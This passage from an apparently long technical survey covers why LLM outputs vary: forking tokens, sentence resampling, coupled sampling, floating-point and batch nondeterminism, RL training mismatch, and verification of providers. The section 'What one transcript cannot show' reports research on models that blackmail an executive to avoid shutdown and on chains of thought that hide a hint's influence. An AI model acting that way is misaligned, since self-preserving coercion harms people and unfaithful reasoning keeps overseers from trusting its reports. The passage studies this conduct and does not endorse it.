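The 20 forks above are made up. To find real ones, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, started with one text generated by GPT-3.5, now an old model. At each token, they substituted every alternative with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the text 30 times from each. A second model extracted the final answers. They weighted these answers by the token probabilities to get a distribution of outcomes at each position, then used a statistical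 test to look for positions where the distribution changed abruptly.

The correct answer to one question was the actress Robin Tunney. This was the most frequent outcome until token 34, where the original text named Mia Sara as the actress born on 19 June 1972 (she was born in 1967). After that, almost every continuation ended in "Mia Sara". Checking only the model's confidence in its last token would have shown nearly 100%, although that answer had a probability of about 40% at the start. Other forks were harder to understand, as in a school mathematics problem whose correct answer was 21, where the most likely answer changed from $504 to $3,528 when an opening bracket followed the words "weekly consumption".

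The team analysed about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share with at least one abrupt change was 63% for joining the last letters of four names, 43% for the knowledge test MMLU, 27% for GSM8K and zero for a simple coin-flip puzzle. This analysis detects only changes along the original text and misses branches the text did not take. The team therefore also estimated the chance of sampling a complete text without drawing any token that greatly shifts the outcome distribution. This chance averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task, and was only 20% for the coin-flip puzzle. If the risk of drawing such a token is 1% at each position, the chance of avoiding one over 150 tokens is 22%.

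With 30 samples, the standard error of a share near one half is 9 percentage points, so some of the apparent movement in these curves must be noise. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Forking Fast* by drawing 1,000 continuations at every position for two questions. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, with sharp changes at a few forks. When they split the samples into separate groups, the difference between groups scaled as sample size to the power of −0.49, close to the −0.5 in the formula above. They found similar exponents in a larger dataset, with 200 samples per position for 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models.

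Most tokens in these texts hardly affected the answer, but a few affected it a great deal. The result supports using the standard error for real models, at least for short multiple-choice reasoning. The team has not tested larger models, longer texts or open-ended answers. Its method for smoothing curves from smaller samples saves most of the computation in stable stretches but gives no advantage at the largest forks, which matter most.

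### Which sentences change the outcome

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, worked with whole sentences. They took ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25 and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. For every sentence $S$ they compared 100 continuations written after it with 100 that started just before it, keeping only those of the second group in which the new sentence $T$ meant something different. The importance of the sentence is the distance between the two sets of answers $A$, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions:

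$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A\mid T\text{ in place of }S)\,\|\,p(A\mid S)\,\big]$$

In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, without dropping the leading zero. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, fell steadily. The share jumped at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, missed this jump, probably because the model had only announced the calculation and not yet done it.

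Across all 20 chains, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than sentences that calculated, whereas the forced answers made calculation look most important. Bogdan and colleagues argue that this is because an earlier plan often determines which calculations follow. Their choice of problems limits what we can conclude from this about how common forks are. If a model solves a problem half the time, something must separate its right runs from its wrong ones, but easy problems may have no such fork.

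Resampling every sentence takes so much computation that later work uses signs of a fork that need less. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) argues that high entropy, which means the probability is spread over many possible next tokens, is an unreliable sign because it often reflects a free choice of wording that doesn't affect the result. The paper's main alternative is to prompt the model for a final answer at successive line breaks and find the largest shift between one response and the next. In one chain for a competition problem, ten positions chosen this way captured 3.6 times as much change in the probability of a correct answer as ten chosen by entropy, six of which fell where the outcome was already certain. In each of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the top-ranked measure was one of the paper's measures of this kind.

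*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) nevertheless finds entropy useful. Resampling where entropy rises sharply gave about 1.36 times as many distinct answers as resampling where it hardly changes. The two findings are compatible because positions where entropy hardly changes are a weak baseline. Bogdan and colleagues had already shown that asking for early answers also has a weakness. A new plan may not show up in the forced answer until some sentences later, once the model has carried it out.

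### What one transcript cannot show

In a well-known test scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Some models then threaten to expose him, and their chains of thought may contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A single transcript can't show whether such a sentence caused the threat, because it contains only one outcome and not what the model would have done without the sentence.

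Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this on four reasoning models, with 20 blackmail transcripts from each and 100 continuations per sentence. Because a model often expresses the idea of a removed sentence again later, they resampled until the idea stayed out of the text, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them changed the outcomes by a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, a change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 53% gives a divergence of about 0.002. Sentences that formed the plan had a larger effect.

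This is good evidence that the written statement had little effect. It is weaker evidence about motives, and Macar and colleagues say that their method cannot rule out a mismatch between the text and the model's internal representations. The measure also keeps only continuations in which the idea never returns. These may differ from the others in more ways than the missing idea, so the comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of removing one sentence.

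Correlation over many transcripts can also mislead. When the same team had a model screen job applications, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" coincided with a refusal 99% of the time but had almost no causal effect, because the preceding text had already determined the answer.

Sometimes the transcript doesn't mention what influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For each of 40 questions, they selected a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They copied longer and longer portions of it into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations each time. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had influenced many small choices, including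 whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. A person who read only the transcript would find plausible steps and no obvious lie.

Editing a transcript by hand is not a reliable substitute for resampling. When researchers inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, blackmail rates changed little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had larger effects, and for some targets blackmail stopped completely. The handwritten text often didn't fit the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignored it or soon overrode it. A handwritten edit that has little effect is therefore weak evidence that the idea it expresses has no influence.

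### Running two versions on the same noise

Comparing two sets of random continuations takes many samples, because chance differences hide the effect being measured. Suppose an intervention inside the model raises the probability that it writes "Texas" rather than "Oklahoma" from 70% to 75%. If the original and altered models use separate noise, they write different words in 40% of pairs (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75), mostly by chance. If they use the same Gumbel noise, they differ in only 5% of pairs, all because of the intervention.

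This is coupled sampling. Corvelo Benz and colleagues use it to compare different models, and their starting point is a thought experiment in which the two models are secretly identical. With separate noise, one copy will beat the other on some questions by luck. With shared noise, the two give the same answer every time. For scores $R$ and $R'$ of two models, they show that

$$\text{Var}_{\text{separate}}(R-R')=\text{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R-R')+2\,\text{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R,R')$$

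Sharing the noise therefore helps whenever the two models tend to succeed and fail together. If "Texas" scores 1 and "Oklahoma" scores 0, the variance of the difference between the models' scores falls from 0.3975 to 0.0475, so about an eighth as many pairs give the same precision. In experiments with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, sharing the noise reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. It doesn't change either model's distribution of outputs, because each model still receives noise from the correct distribution.

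The example has only one decision. In longer texts, the two runs have different contexts after the first token that differs, and if one run adds a word, the shared noise no longer lines up with the same points in the argument. The first difference can still be attributed to the intervention. Later differences follow from it and can be large even if the intervention was slight.

Shared noise also lets researchers examine what a particular text would have been if the prompt or model had been different. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records the noise behind a piece of student writing, changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise on the new logits. Ravfogel and colleagues instead start from an existing text and draw noise values consistent with the model having produced it, so they need no recording. They used this method to test common interventions on GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B and found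 side effects. For instance, interventions on gender also changed completions unrelated to gender.

The answer to such a what-if question depends on how the sampler works, even when two samplers have identical probabilities. With Gumbel noise, a token that won the first time wins again under the same noise if its probability has grown by at least as large a factor as any other token's. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which token A wins with a probability of 0.6 against 0.4, so it must win again at 0.7 against 0.3. Another common method lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token under a random point. Suppose A, B and C, in that order, have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and the point is 0.32, so B wins. If an intervention changes the probabilities to 0.35, 0.5 and 0.15, the same point falls on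 A, although B's probability grew most. As Ravfogel and colleagues stress, observing the model's outputs cannot show which account of what would have happened is right. A recorded run from a known sampler avoids part of this problem, because the noise and the rule for using it are then facts about the system.

### The case for keeping variability

Joshi and colleagues object to determinism as a default. They argue that a language model defines a distribution over texts, so reducing it to one text hides properties that matter. A model may solve a problem by a route that greedy decoding never takes. It may also produce a harmful text in 1% of runs. Greedy decoding will miss that text unless it happens to be the greedy one, while 300 sampled runs have a 95% chance of containing it at least once.

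Their experiment on language tasks supports a narrower claim. They tested 17 models on four tasks from GLUE, an older benchmark for language understanding, and on reworded versions of the same questions. Each model answered once with greedy decoding, which is deterministic, and ten times with sampling, where the majority answer counted. They divided accuracy on the reworded questions by accuracy on the originals. For the model they list only as Claude, this ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with voting. The gain may come from combining ten answers. It doesn't show that repeatability is harmful, because with ten recorded seeds and repeatable logits, the majority vote would be the same every time.

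A decoder that samples with a known seed is deterministic, yet it can produce any token sequence that has a positive probability. Joshi and colleagues' argument is therefore mistaken to equate repeatable computation with greedy decoding, as their definition of bitwise determinism does by excluding sampling. They accept that debugging, regression tests and some audits need exact repetition, and a recorded seed can provide it while preserving the range of outputs. An auditor could run a prompt with seeds 1 to 1,000, estimate how often each outcome occurs, and replay run 417 if it contains something alarming. Replaying it with one sentence or one internal feature changed would then help to show what caused the outcome, which a saved transcript cannot do.

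Using one fixed seed for every request would hide the rest of the distribution, just as greedy decoding does. A provider who could choose the seeds after seeing the results could leave out the bad runs, so the auditor should choose the seeds, or both sides should agree on them beforehand. Run 417 can be replayed only if the servers compute the same logits again, whatever other requests they are handling.

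## Why identical prompts produce different numbers, and how to prevent it

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the decimal point. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,234, rounds it to 1,230, and then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition isn't associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the result.

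Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab added four positive numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the computer returned 102 different results, all within $10^{-16}$ of zero. When numbers differ greatly in size, rounding can erase the smaller one entirely. For example, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

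Language models mostly compute long sums. In Llama-3, where a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, each entry of a query vector is a sum of 4,096 products. Most models store their numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that GPU routines commonly add in 32 bits. This makes the rounding errors smaller, but the order of addition still affects the result.

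### Why thread timing is not the main cause

A popular explanation for varying outputs starts with the fact that a GPU's many cores work at the same time. If each core uses an atomic add to put its contribution into a shared total as soon as it is ready, the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first. Two identical runs can then give different sums.

This happens in some programs, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that it is not inevitable. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave bit-for-bit identical results. The kernels for such operations rarely need atomic adds. To sum the numbers in each of 500 vectors, each core can take whole vectors and add their numbers in order. For a single vector of 100 numbers, five cores can add 20 numbers each, and one core can then add the five subtotals in a fixed order. According to the post, a typical forward pass contains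 no atomic adds, although one common routine for computing gradients does.

Zhang and colleagues are less categorical. The sources of variation they list include kernels that split a sum and combine the parts in an order that depends on thread scheduling. Timing may therefore matter on some systems, but it can't explain why a server still gives users different answers to the same prompt when all its kernels return the same output for the same input.

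### How the load on a server changes the sum

Identical prompts can produce different numbers on such a server because kernels divide up a sum differently depending on the size of their input. That size depends on how many requests the server is processing together in a batch, and therefore on how busy the server is.

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, once alone and once as the first of 2,048 rows. The other rows should not affect the first row's results, but these differed by up to 1,669 between the two calculations. The difference was the same every time the program ran. It was unusually large because the test used products of up to about a million that mostly cancelled out.

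The content of the other requests doesn't matter in this mechanism. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a token's numbers change only because the kernel arranges that token's own sum differently. Batch-invariant kernels avoid this by using the same arrangement for every batch size. Servers with ordinary processors or Google's TPUs have the same problem as those with GPUs, because it comes from how kernels divide their work.

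The test that produced 80 different texts from 1,000 greedy runs used Qwen3-235B and the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, the most common text had appeared only 78 times. Batch-invariant kernels removed all of this variation, which is strong evidence that batch size caused it in this setup.

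### Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention

Many operations in a layer treat each number separately, so batch size normally has no effect on them. Three operations add up many numbers. The simplest is normalisation, which rescales a hidden state $x$ of $n$ numbers to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight $g_i$:

$$y_i=\frac{g_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j^2}}$$

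With 200 hidden states in the batch, each core can process whole hidden states, adding the squares for each in a fixed order. That order stays the same with 2,000 hidden states, because each core just handles more of them. With only a few, most cores would be idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum between several cores, which changes how the additions are grouped.

Matrix multiplication is similar. The usual kernel cuts the output into tiles of, for example, 128 by 128 numbers, and one core computes each tile. A 1,024 by 1,024 output has 64 tiles, which would leave 50 of the 114 cores idle on the Nvidia H100 GPU that Gond and colleagues used. To use those cores, a kernel can split each sum into parts, a method called split-K. Different hardware instructions can also be worthwhile for small batches, and they may add numbers in a different order internally.

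Attention is harder to fix because it also sums over earlier tokens, and servers often process a sequence in pieces. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones arriving. Some kernels handle the cached and new tokens separately, dividing the cached tokens into blocks of 32, 32 and 16 and the new ones into blocks of 32 and 16. If all 128 tokens arrive together with an empty cache, there are four blocks of 32. The last token reads the same 128 keys and values either way, but its attention output can differ because the subtotals cover different groups of tokens.

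The solution is to write the new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel starts, so the kernel always works on one continuous list. Handling cached and new tokens separately may explain some of Verma's result that turning on prefix caching changed the text for a third or more of the problems, since reusing a prefix changes which tokens are cached and which are new.

Generating text causes another problem for attention. Each request has only one new token at a time, so when there are few requests with long caches, the kernel has to split the cache to keep the cores busy. It might split a cache of 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 on a quiet server and two parts of 500 on a busier one. Fixing the number of parts isn't enough, so Thinking Machines Lab fixes their size. A cache of 1,000 tokens is then always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

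### Models with experts and models on several GPUs

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many feedforward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If two experts have almost the same router score, a rounding error can change which one processes the token, and the hidden state may then change by much more than the original error.

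*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect by comparing the logits that two programs computed from the same weights and text. For an ordinary model, the differences were about the size of bfloat16 rounding errors. For a mixture of experts, most differences were also small, but some were far larger, and large differences became more common as the two programs picked different experts in more layers.

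In a mixture-of-experts model, the result can also depend on what other users have written. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on systems that limit each expert's capacity, where other requests in the batch can affect which experts process a token. Batch-invariant arithmetic wouldn't remove this dependence. The dependence evidently didn't affect the Feynman test, because Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model and its 1,000 texts were identical once the order of addition was fixed.

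Large models often run on several GPUs, which share the work of each layer in an arrangement called tensor parallelism. Some matrices are divided so that each GPU computes different outputs, and this leaves every sum intact. Others are divided so that each GPU computes part of every output, and the GPUs then add their parts:

$$XW=\sum_{i=1}^{C}X_iW_i$$

Here $C$ is the number of GPUs, and $X_i$ and $W_i$ are the slices of the input and the weights on GPU $i$. With the three-digit arithmetic used earlier, the total of 1,230, 4, 4 and 4 depends on $C$. One GPU adding from left to right gets 1,230. With two GPUs, the first adds 1,230 and 4 to get 1,230, the second adds 4 and 4 to get 8, and the total rounds to 1,240. Batch-invariant kernels can't prevent this, because changing $C$ changes the sum each GPU has to do.

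Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems with fixed random seeds. They used one, two, four and eight GPUs with batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, for a total of 12 configurations. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, every configuration produced a different text. Batch-invariant kernels still produced an average of 7.87 different texts per problem, because they gave consistent results across batch sizes only with one or two GPUs. One text from each of those two settings and three each from the four-GPU and eight-GPU settings would make eight, close to the measured average.

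Changing only the number of GPUs also shifted the model's accuracy on these problems by more than 4%. The competition has 30 problems, so each one accounts for over three percentage points, and the figure may not hold on larger tests.

Zhang and colleagues remove the variation by adding the terms in a fixed tree. They add neighbouring terms in pairs, then add neighbouring sums in pairs, and so on until one sum remains. One GPU can compute the whole tree, or two GPUs can each compute half before the last step combines the halves. The pairs are the same either way, so the result is too. With this method and the batch-invariant kernels, each of the four models they tested produced the same text for a given problem in every configuration. A different type of GPU or a new software version can still change the numbers, because either may use different instructions.

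### What a fixed order costs

A batch-invariant kernel has to do without the arrangements that make small batches fast. Published measurements of the cost vary considerably:

| Test | Without fixed order | With fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: Qwen3-8B on vLLM, 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens | 26 seconds | 55 seconds; 42 with a better attention kernel |
| Gond and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B on SGLang, 4,096 requests | Baseline | 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second |
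| Zhang and colleagues: Qwen3-8B on SGLang with four GPUs | Baseline | 10 to 33% longer |
| The same, with the fixed tree across GPUs | Baseline | 22 to 63% longer |

vLLM and SGLang are widely used open-source programs for serving language models. By January 2026, both had adopted batch-invariant kernels for a deterministic mode, according to Gond and colleagues. Their figures come from a pre-release version of SGLang, 0.5.3rc0, and the vLLM figures in the table come from the original demonstration, which its developers had made little effort to optimise. Newer versions may well be faster.

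The slowdown depends heavily on how the kernels are implemented. Thinking Machines Lab reports that its matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library, cuBLAS. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on a matrix from Llama 3.1 8B and found them 63% slower at peak speed, partly because the kernels don't use some features of newer GPUs. Further engineering could reduce that part of the slowdown, but the part that comes from giving up split sums at small batch sizes is harder to avoid.

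Delays grow by more than these percentages when a server is near its limit. In Gond and colleagues' test, turning on SGLang's deterministic mode raised the median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds at 12 requests per second, and from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds at 18. A single deterministic request also slows down the other requests in its batch. A batch of 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second, but when one of the 11 had to be deterministic, the whole batch used the slower kernels and produced about 415.

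### Fast decoding with later verification

LLM-42, proposed by Gond and colleagues, lets the server decode at full speed and corrects the result afterwards. It relies on a property of most kernels that is weaker than batch invariance. For an input of a given size, they process every row the same way, so a token's numbers don't depend on its position in the batch or on the other rows. A fixed-size forward pass should therefore give the same numbers at any load.

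Suppose the server has already confirmed one token and decodes three more in the usual way, along with whatever other requests are present. It then feeds all four tokens through the model again in a separate pass of fixed size, which predicts the token after each one. If the first three predictions match the decoded tokens, the server confirms them and also keeps the fourth prediction, because it comes from the repeatable pass. If only the first prediction matches, the server keeps that token, replaces the second with the prediction from the fixed pass, discards the third and continues from there. Every check therefore confirms at least one new token, and users receive only confirmed tokens.

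Even when the tokens match, small differences in the cached keys and values might change which token is chosen later, so LLM-42 overwrites them with those from the fixed pass. It also avoids mixing prompts arbitrarily when it processes them. For requests with a temperature above zero, it uses SGLang's seeded sampler, which computes the Gumbel noise from the seed, so other users' requests can't shift the random sequence.

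The method is efficient because disagreements are rare. When Llama 3.1 8B processed 350 requests alone and again in changing batches, hundreds of tokens usually matched before the first difference. Checking many tokens at once makes better use of the GPU, but if a mismatch occurs early in a long window, the server has to recompute everything after it. The server recomputed 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46.4% when it checked 256. The method therefore checks short windows from several requests together.

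In the example with 11 requests, of which one had to be deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 for ordinary decoding. When every request had to be deterministic, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of the tested workloads, where it was 6% slower. These results are for one model with 8 billion parameters. The guarantee depends on every operation in the checking pass behaving consistently, including the exchange of partial sums between GPUs. One common method for that exchange adds numbers in an order that depends on their position in the batch, so LLM-42 needs a different one.

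### When the trainer and the sampler disagree

Repeatable numbers also matter for training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to many problems, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make tokens from good answers more likely. The standard calculation assumes that training is on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the same model that the trainer is adjusting. In practice, a fast program such as vLLM runs the model to generate the answers, and a separate program computes the adjustments. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they use the same weights.

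*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from one Qwen3-8B answer. The sampler's most probable continuation of "The problem states" was "that". The trainer, using the same weights, assigned a probability of 56% to a colon followed by a blank line. Most other tokens in the sentence had nearly the same probability in both programs.

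To test whether such differences matter, the team built VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model once with VeXact and once with ordinary vLLM. The vLLM run improved at first but deteriorated after step 280, and its validation score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached 0.534. A smaller model without experts also became unstable when vLLM generated the answers, so changes in routing can't be the only cause.

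Zhang and colleagues report a similar benefit when they made a sampler on four GPUs match a trainer that uses a different arrangement. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 73% of school mathematics questions correctly, compared with 68% with only batch-invariant kernels and 60% with neither method.

A common alternative to exact matching is importance sampling. It multiplies each token's contribution by the trainer's probability $p$ divided by the sampler's probability $q$, so that tokens the sampler produces too often count for less. Yu and colleagues show why this can go wrong. They measure the disagreement by $\varepsilon$, the difference between the logarithms of the odds that the two programs give a token, and derive

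$$\frac{p}{q}=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon=1$, a token with $p=0.99$ gets a weight of 1.02, but one with $p=0.2$ gets 2.37. In mixtures of experts, $\varepsilon$ is occasionally very large, so a few tokens can dominate an update. Most methods cap the weight at a fixed value. Yu and colleagues use a cap that depends on the token's probability, and their method had the highest average accuracy of those they compared on three mixtures of experts.

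Different numbers are only one reason for the mismatch. To save time, many systems let the sampler continue with old weights while the trainer moves on. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two causes by having the trainer also compute each token's probability with the sampler's old weights. If $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ are the trainer's probabilities with the current and the old weights, then

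$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{q}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

Suppose the sampler gives "Texas" a probability of 0.600, and the trainer gives it 0.612 with the sampler's old weights and 0.700 with the current weights. The numerical discrepancy is 0.020 nats, the policy lag is 0.134 nats, and the total is 0.154 nats. For small values, 0.01 nats is a relative difference of about 1% in probability.

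The team trained small Qwen3 models for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A sampler that used 8-bit numbers had a numerical discrepancy of about 0.02 nats per token throughout. For a 16-bit sampler that kept its initial weights, the discrepancy was below 0.001, but the policy lag grew by two orders of magnitude. A method that worked well against one problem could fail against the other, as the accuracy of the 0.6-billion-parameter model after training shows:

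| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Sampler with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

On-policy training took the model from 8.2% to 46.5%. If every possible next token earned the same reward, on-policy training would leave the probabilities unchanged on average, but a mismatched sampler makes the trainer drift towards it or away from it. Score centering subtracts this drift, which is enough when the discrepancy is constant, because the discrepancy then biases each update by about the same amount. With policy lag, the bias grows, because each biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler and so increases the bias of the next one.

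Importance sampling interrupts this cycle only while the importance weights remain similar to one another. Li and colleagues track this with the effective sample size, which is one divided by the average squared weight. If half the tokens had a weight of 2 and the other half 0, the effective sample size would be 0.5, since only half the tokens would count. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell below 0.5 at step 11. From then on, the importance-sampling run moved away from on-policy training, and it ended with an accuracy of 0.5%.

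The paper's own method, the discrepancy-lag correction, centres the numerical discrepancy, limits the weights that result from policy lag, and copies the new weights to the sampler when the effective sample size falls below 0.5. It reached 51.9% and took 113 seconds per step. In this setup, on-policy training, which copies the weights at every step, was both faster and more accurate. It reached 57.6% and took 50 seconds per step, including 1.2 seconds for the copying. The correction could be worth using in larger systems that write answers and train at the same time, but the experiments don't show this.

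Using matching deterministic kernels in both programs removes the numerical discrepancy but not the policy lag. Forty steps are also too few to rule out slow damage from small discrepancies, since Zhong and colleagues' vLLM run deteriorated only after 280 steps. In their runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average discrepancy was small, but it was close to 1 nat for a few tokens.

### Checking a provider's output despite the noise

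A customer who pays for a particular model may want to check that the provider is running it. Karvonen and colleagues mention tests of companies offering the model Kimi K2, some of which reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference on a rough measure of how the model used tools. They also describe a fault at Anthropic that prevented the most probable tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. If the provider and the customer had the same hardware and deterministic software, the customer could repeat the run and compare the outputs. Most providers and customers don't, so even an honest provider's output can differ from the customer's.

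DiFR, short for divergence from reference, measures how large the differences are. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed, so both add the same Gumbel noise to their logits. The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, and calculates for each token

$$\delta=\big(z_{\hat t}+\tau g_{\hat t}\big)-\big(z_{t^*}+\tau g_{t^*}\big)$$

where $t^*$ is the provider's token and $\hat t$ is the one with the highest total in the verifier's calculation. In the earlier example with a temperature of 1, the totals were 6.5 for "Houston", 6.2 for "Austin" and 4.1 for "Dallas". If the provider's text has "Houston", $\delta$ is 0. With "Austin" it is 0.3, and with "Dallas" 2.4. Rounding errors occasionally produce small values, so the verifier averages $\delta$ over many tokens and compares the result with that of honest systems.

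Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched between systems running the model as specified. Within 300 tokens, their method almost perfectly detected 4-bit weights, which a provider might secretly use to cut costs. Smaller changes, such as an 8-bit KV cache, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because even an altered model picks the same token most of the time.

The shared seed makes cheating difficult. Without one, a verifier can still check whether the tokens have plausible probabilities on average, but a provider with an altered model can adjust the temperature until the average looks right. In tests of this attack, the simple check did little better than guessing, while DiFR still worked. For open models, customers can do without a shared seed by sending some test prompts at temperature zero.

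A second version of the method compares hidden states. The provider multiplies them by a random matrix that both sides know, which condenses thousands of numbers into a few, and sends the result with the text. This can detect 4-bit weights from only two tokens, because hidden states differ even where the chosen tokens agree. But it doesn't show that the text came from the model's sampler, because a provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and send matching numbers.

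Both versions need a definition of acceptable noise, which is their main weakness when hardware varies. For Qwen3-30B, a mixture of experts, the differences between two types of GPU were large enough to hide a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the verifier used simple averages. Giving more weight to rare large deviations restored good performance. A legitimate alternative to vLLM, from Hugging Face, differed from it about as much as a system with an 8-bit cache did. The researchers left it out of their main comparison and argue that users must decide whether to accept differences of that size.

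## How a rounding difference becomes a different line of reasoning

Under greedy decoding, a rounding error can change the text only by changing which token has the highest logit. In the Dallas example, the logit for "Austin" is 3 higher than the logit for "Dallas", a gap far too large for rounding to normally overcome. The risk is at near ties, where the two highest logits are almost equal. Whether a difference in the last digit of a sum ever changes the top token at a near tie depends on how the layers change that difference and whether it persists from one token to the next.

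### What each part of a layer does to a small error

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured how the 28 layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, affect small perturbations. For each part of a layer, they examined the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each output number changes with each input number. Multiplying a small perturbation of the input by this matrix gives the change in the output. The matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any perturbation. If the norm is above 1, that part of the layer enlarges errors in at least one direction.

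The feedforward part of every layer had a spectral norm above 1. Even perturbations in random directions grew on average, except in the first few layers, and they grew most near the output.

In attention, a small perturbation changes both the values $v_s$ and their weights $w_{t,s}$:

$$\delta(\text{output}_t)\approx\sum_{s\le t}\big(w_{t,s}\,\delta v_s+\delta w_{t,s}\,v_s\big)$$

The first term is a weighted average of the errors in the values, so it can't exceed the largest of those errors, although the learned matrices that produce the values may already have enlarged them. The second term comes from changes in the attention weights. It would vanish if every position attended to only one token, but attention in this model was much more spread out, with an entropy of 40 to 80% of the maximum. The spectral norm of attention as a whole was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the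 square root of the number of tokens.

Normalisation usually reduces rounding errors. It divides each hidden state by its size, which removes any error that affects only the size. Other errors are divided by the same amount, so they shrink if the hidden state is large.

The residual connection adds each part's output to its input instead of replacing the input. An error in the input therefore passes to later layers, including the component that normalisation removed. The paper's abstract lists residual connections among the features that promote stability, but its analysis shows that they also preserve errors.

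When the team perturbed the input vector of one token, the error grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. Doubling the initial perturbation roughly doubled the error in the middle layers. The 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-4-mini behaved the same way. A single forward pass therefore amplifies an error by a limited factor.

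### Perturbations as small as the rounding

This proportional response ends when a perturbation is about as small as the rounding errors. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied that range in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, mostly using 32-bit numbers (float32). They shifted the input vectors $x$ of a prompt by a distance $\varepsilon$ in a direction $v$ and measured how far the final hidden state $f$ moved:

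$$\kappa=\frac{\lVert f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)\rVert}{\varepsilon}$$

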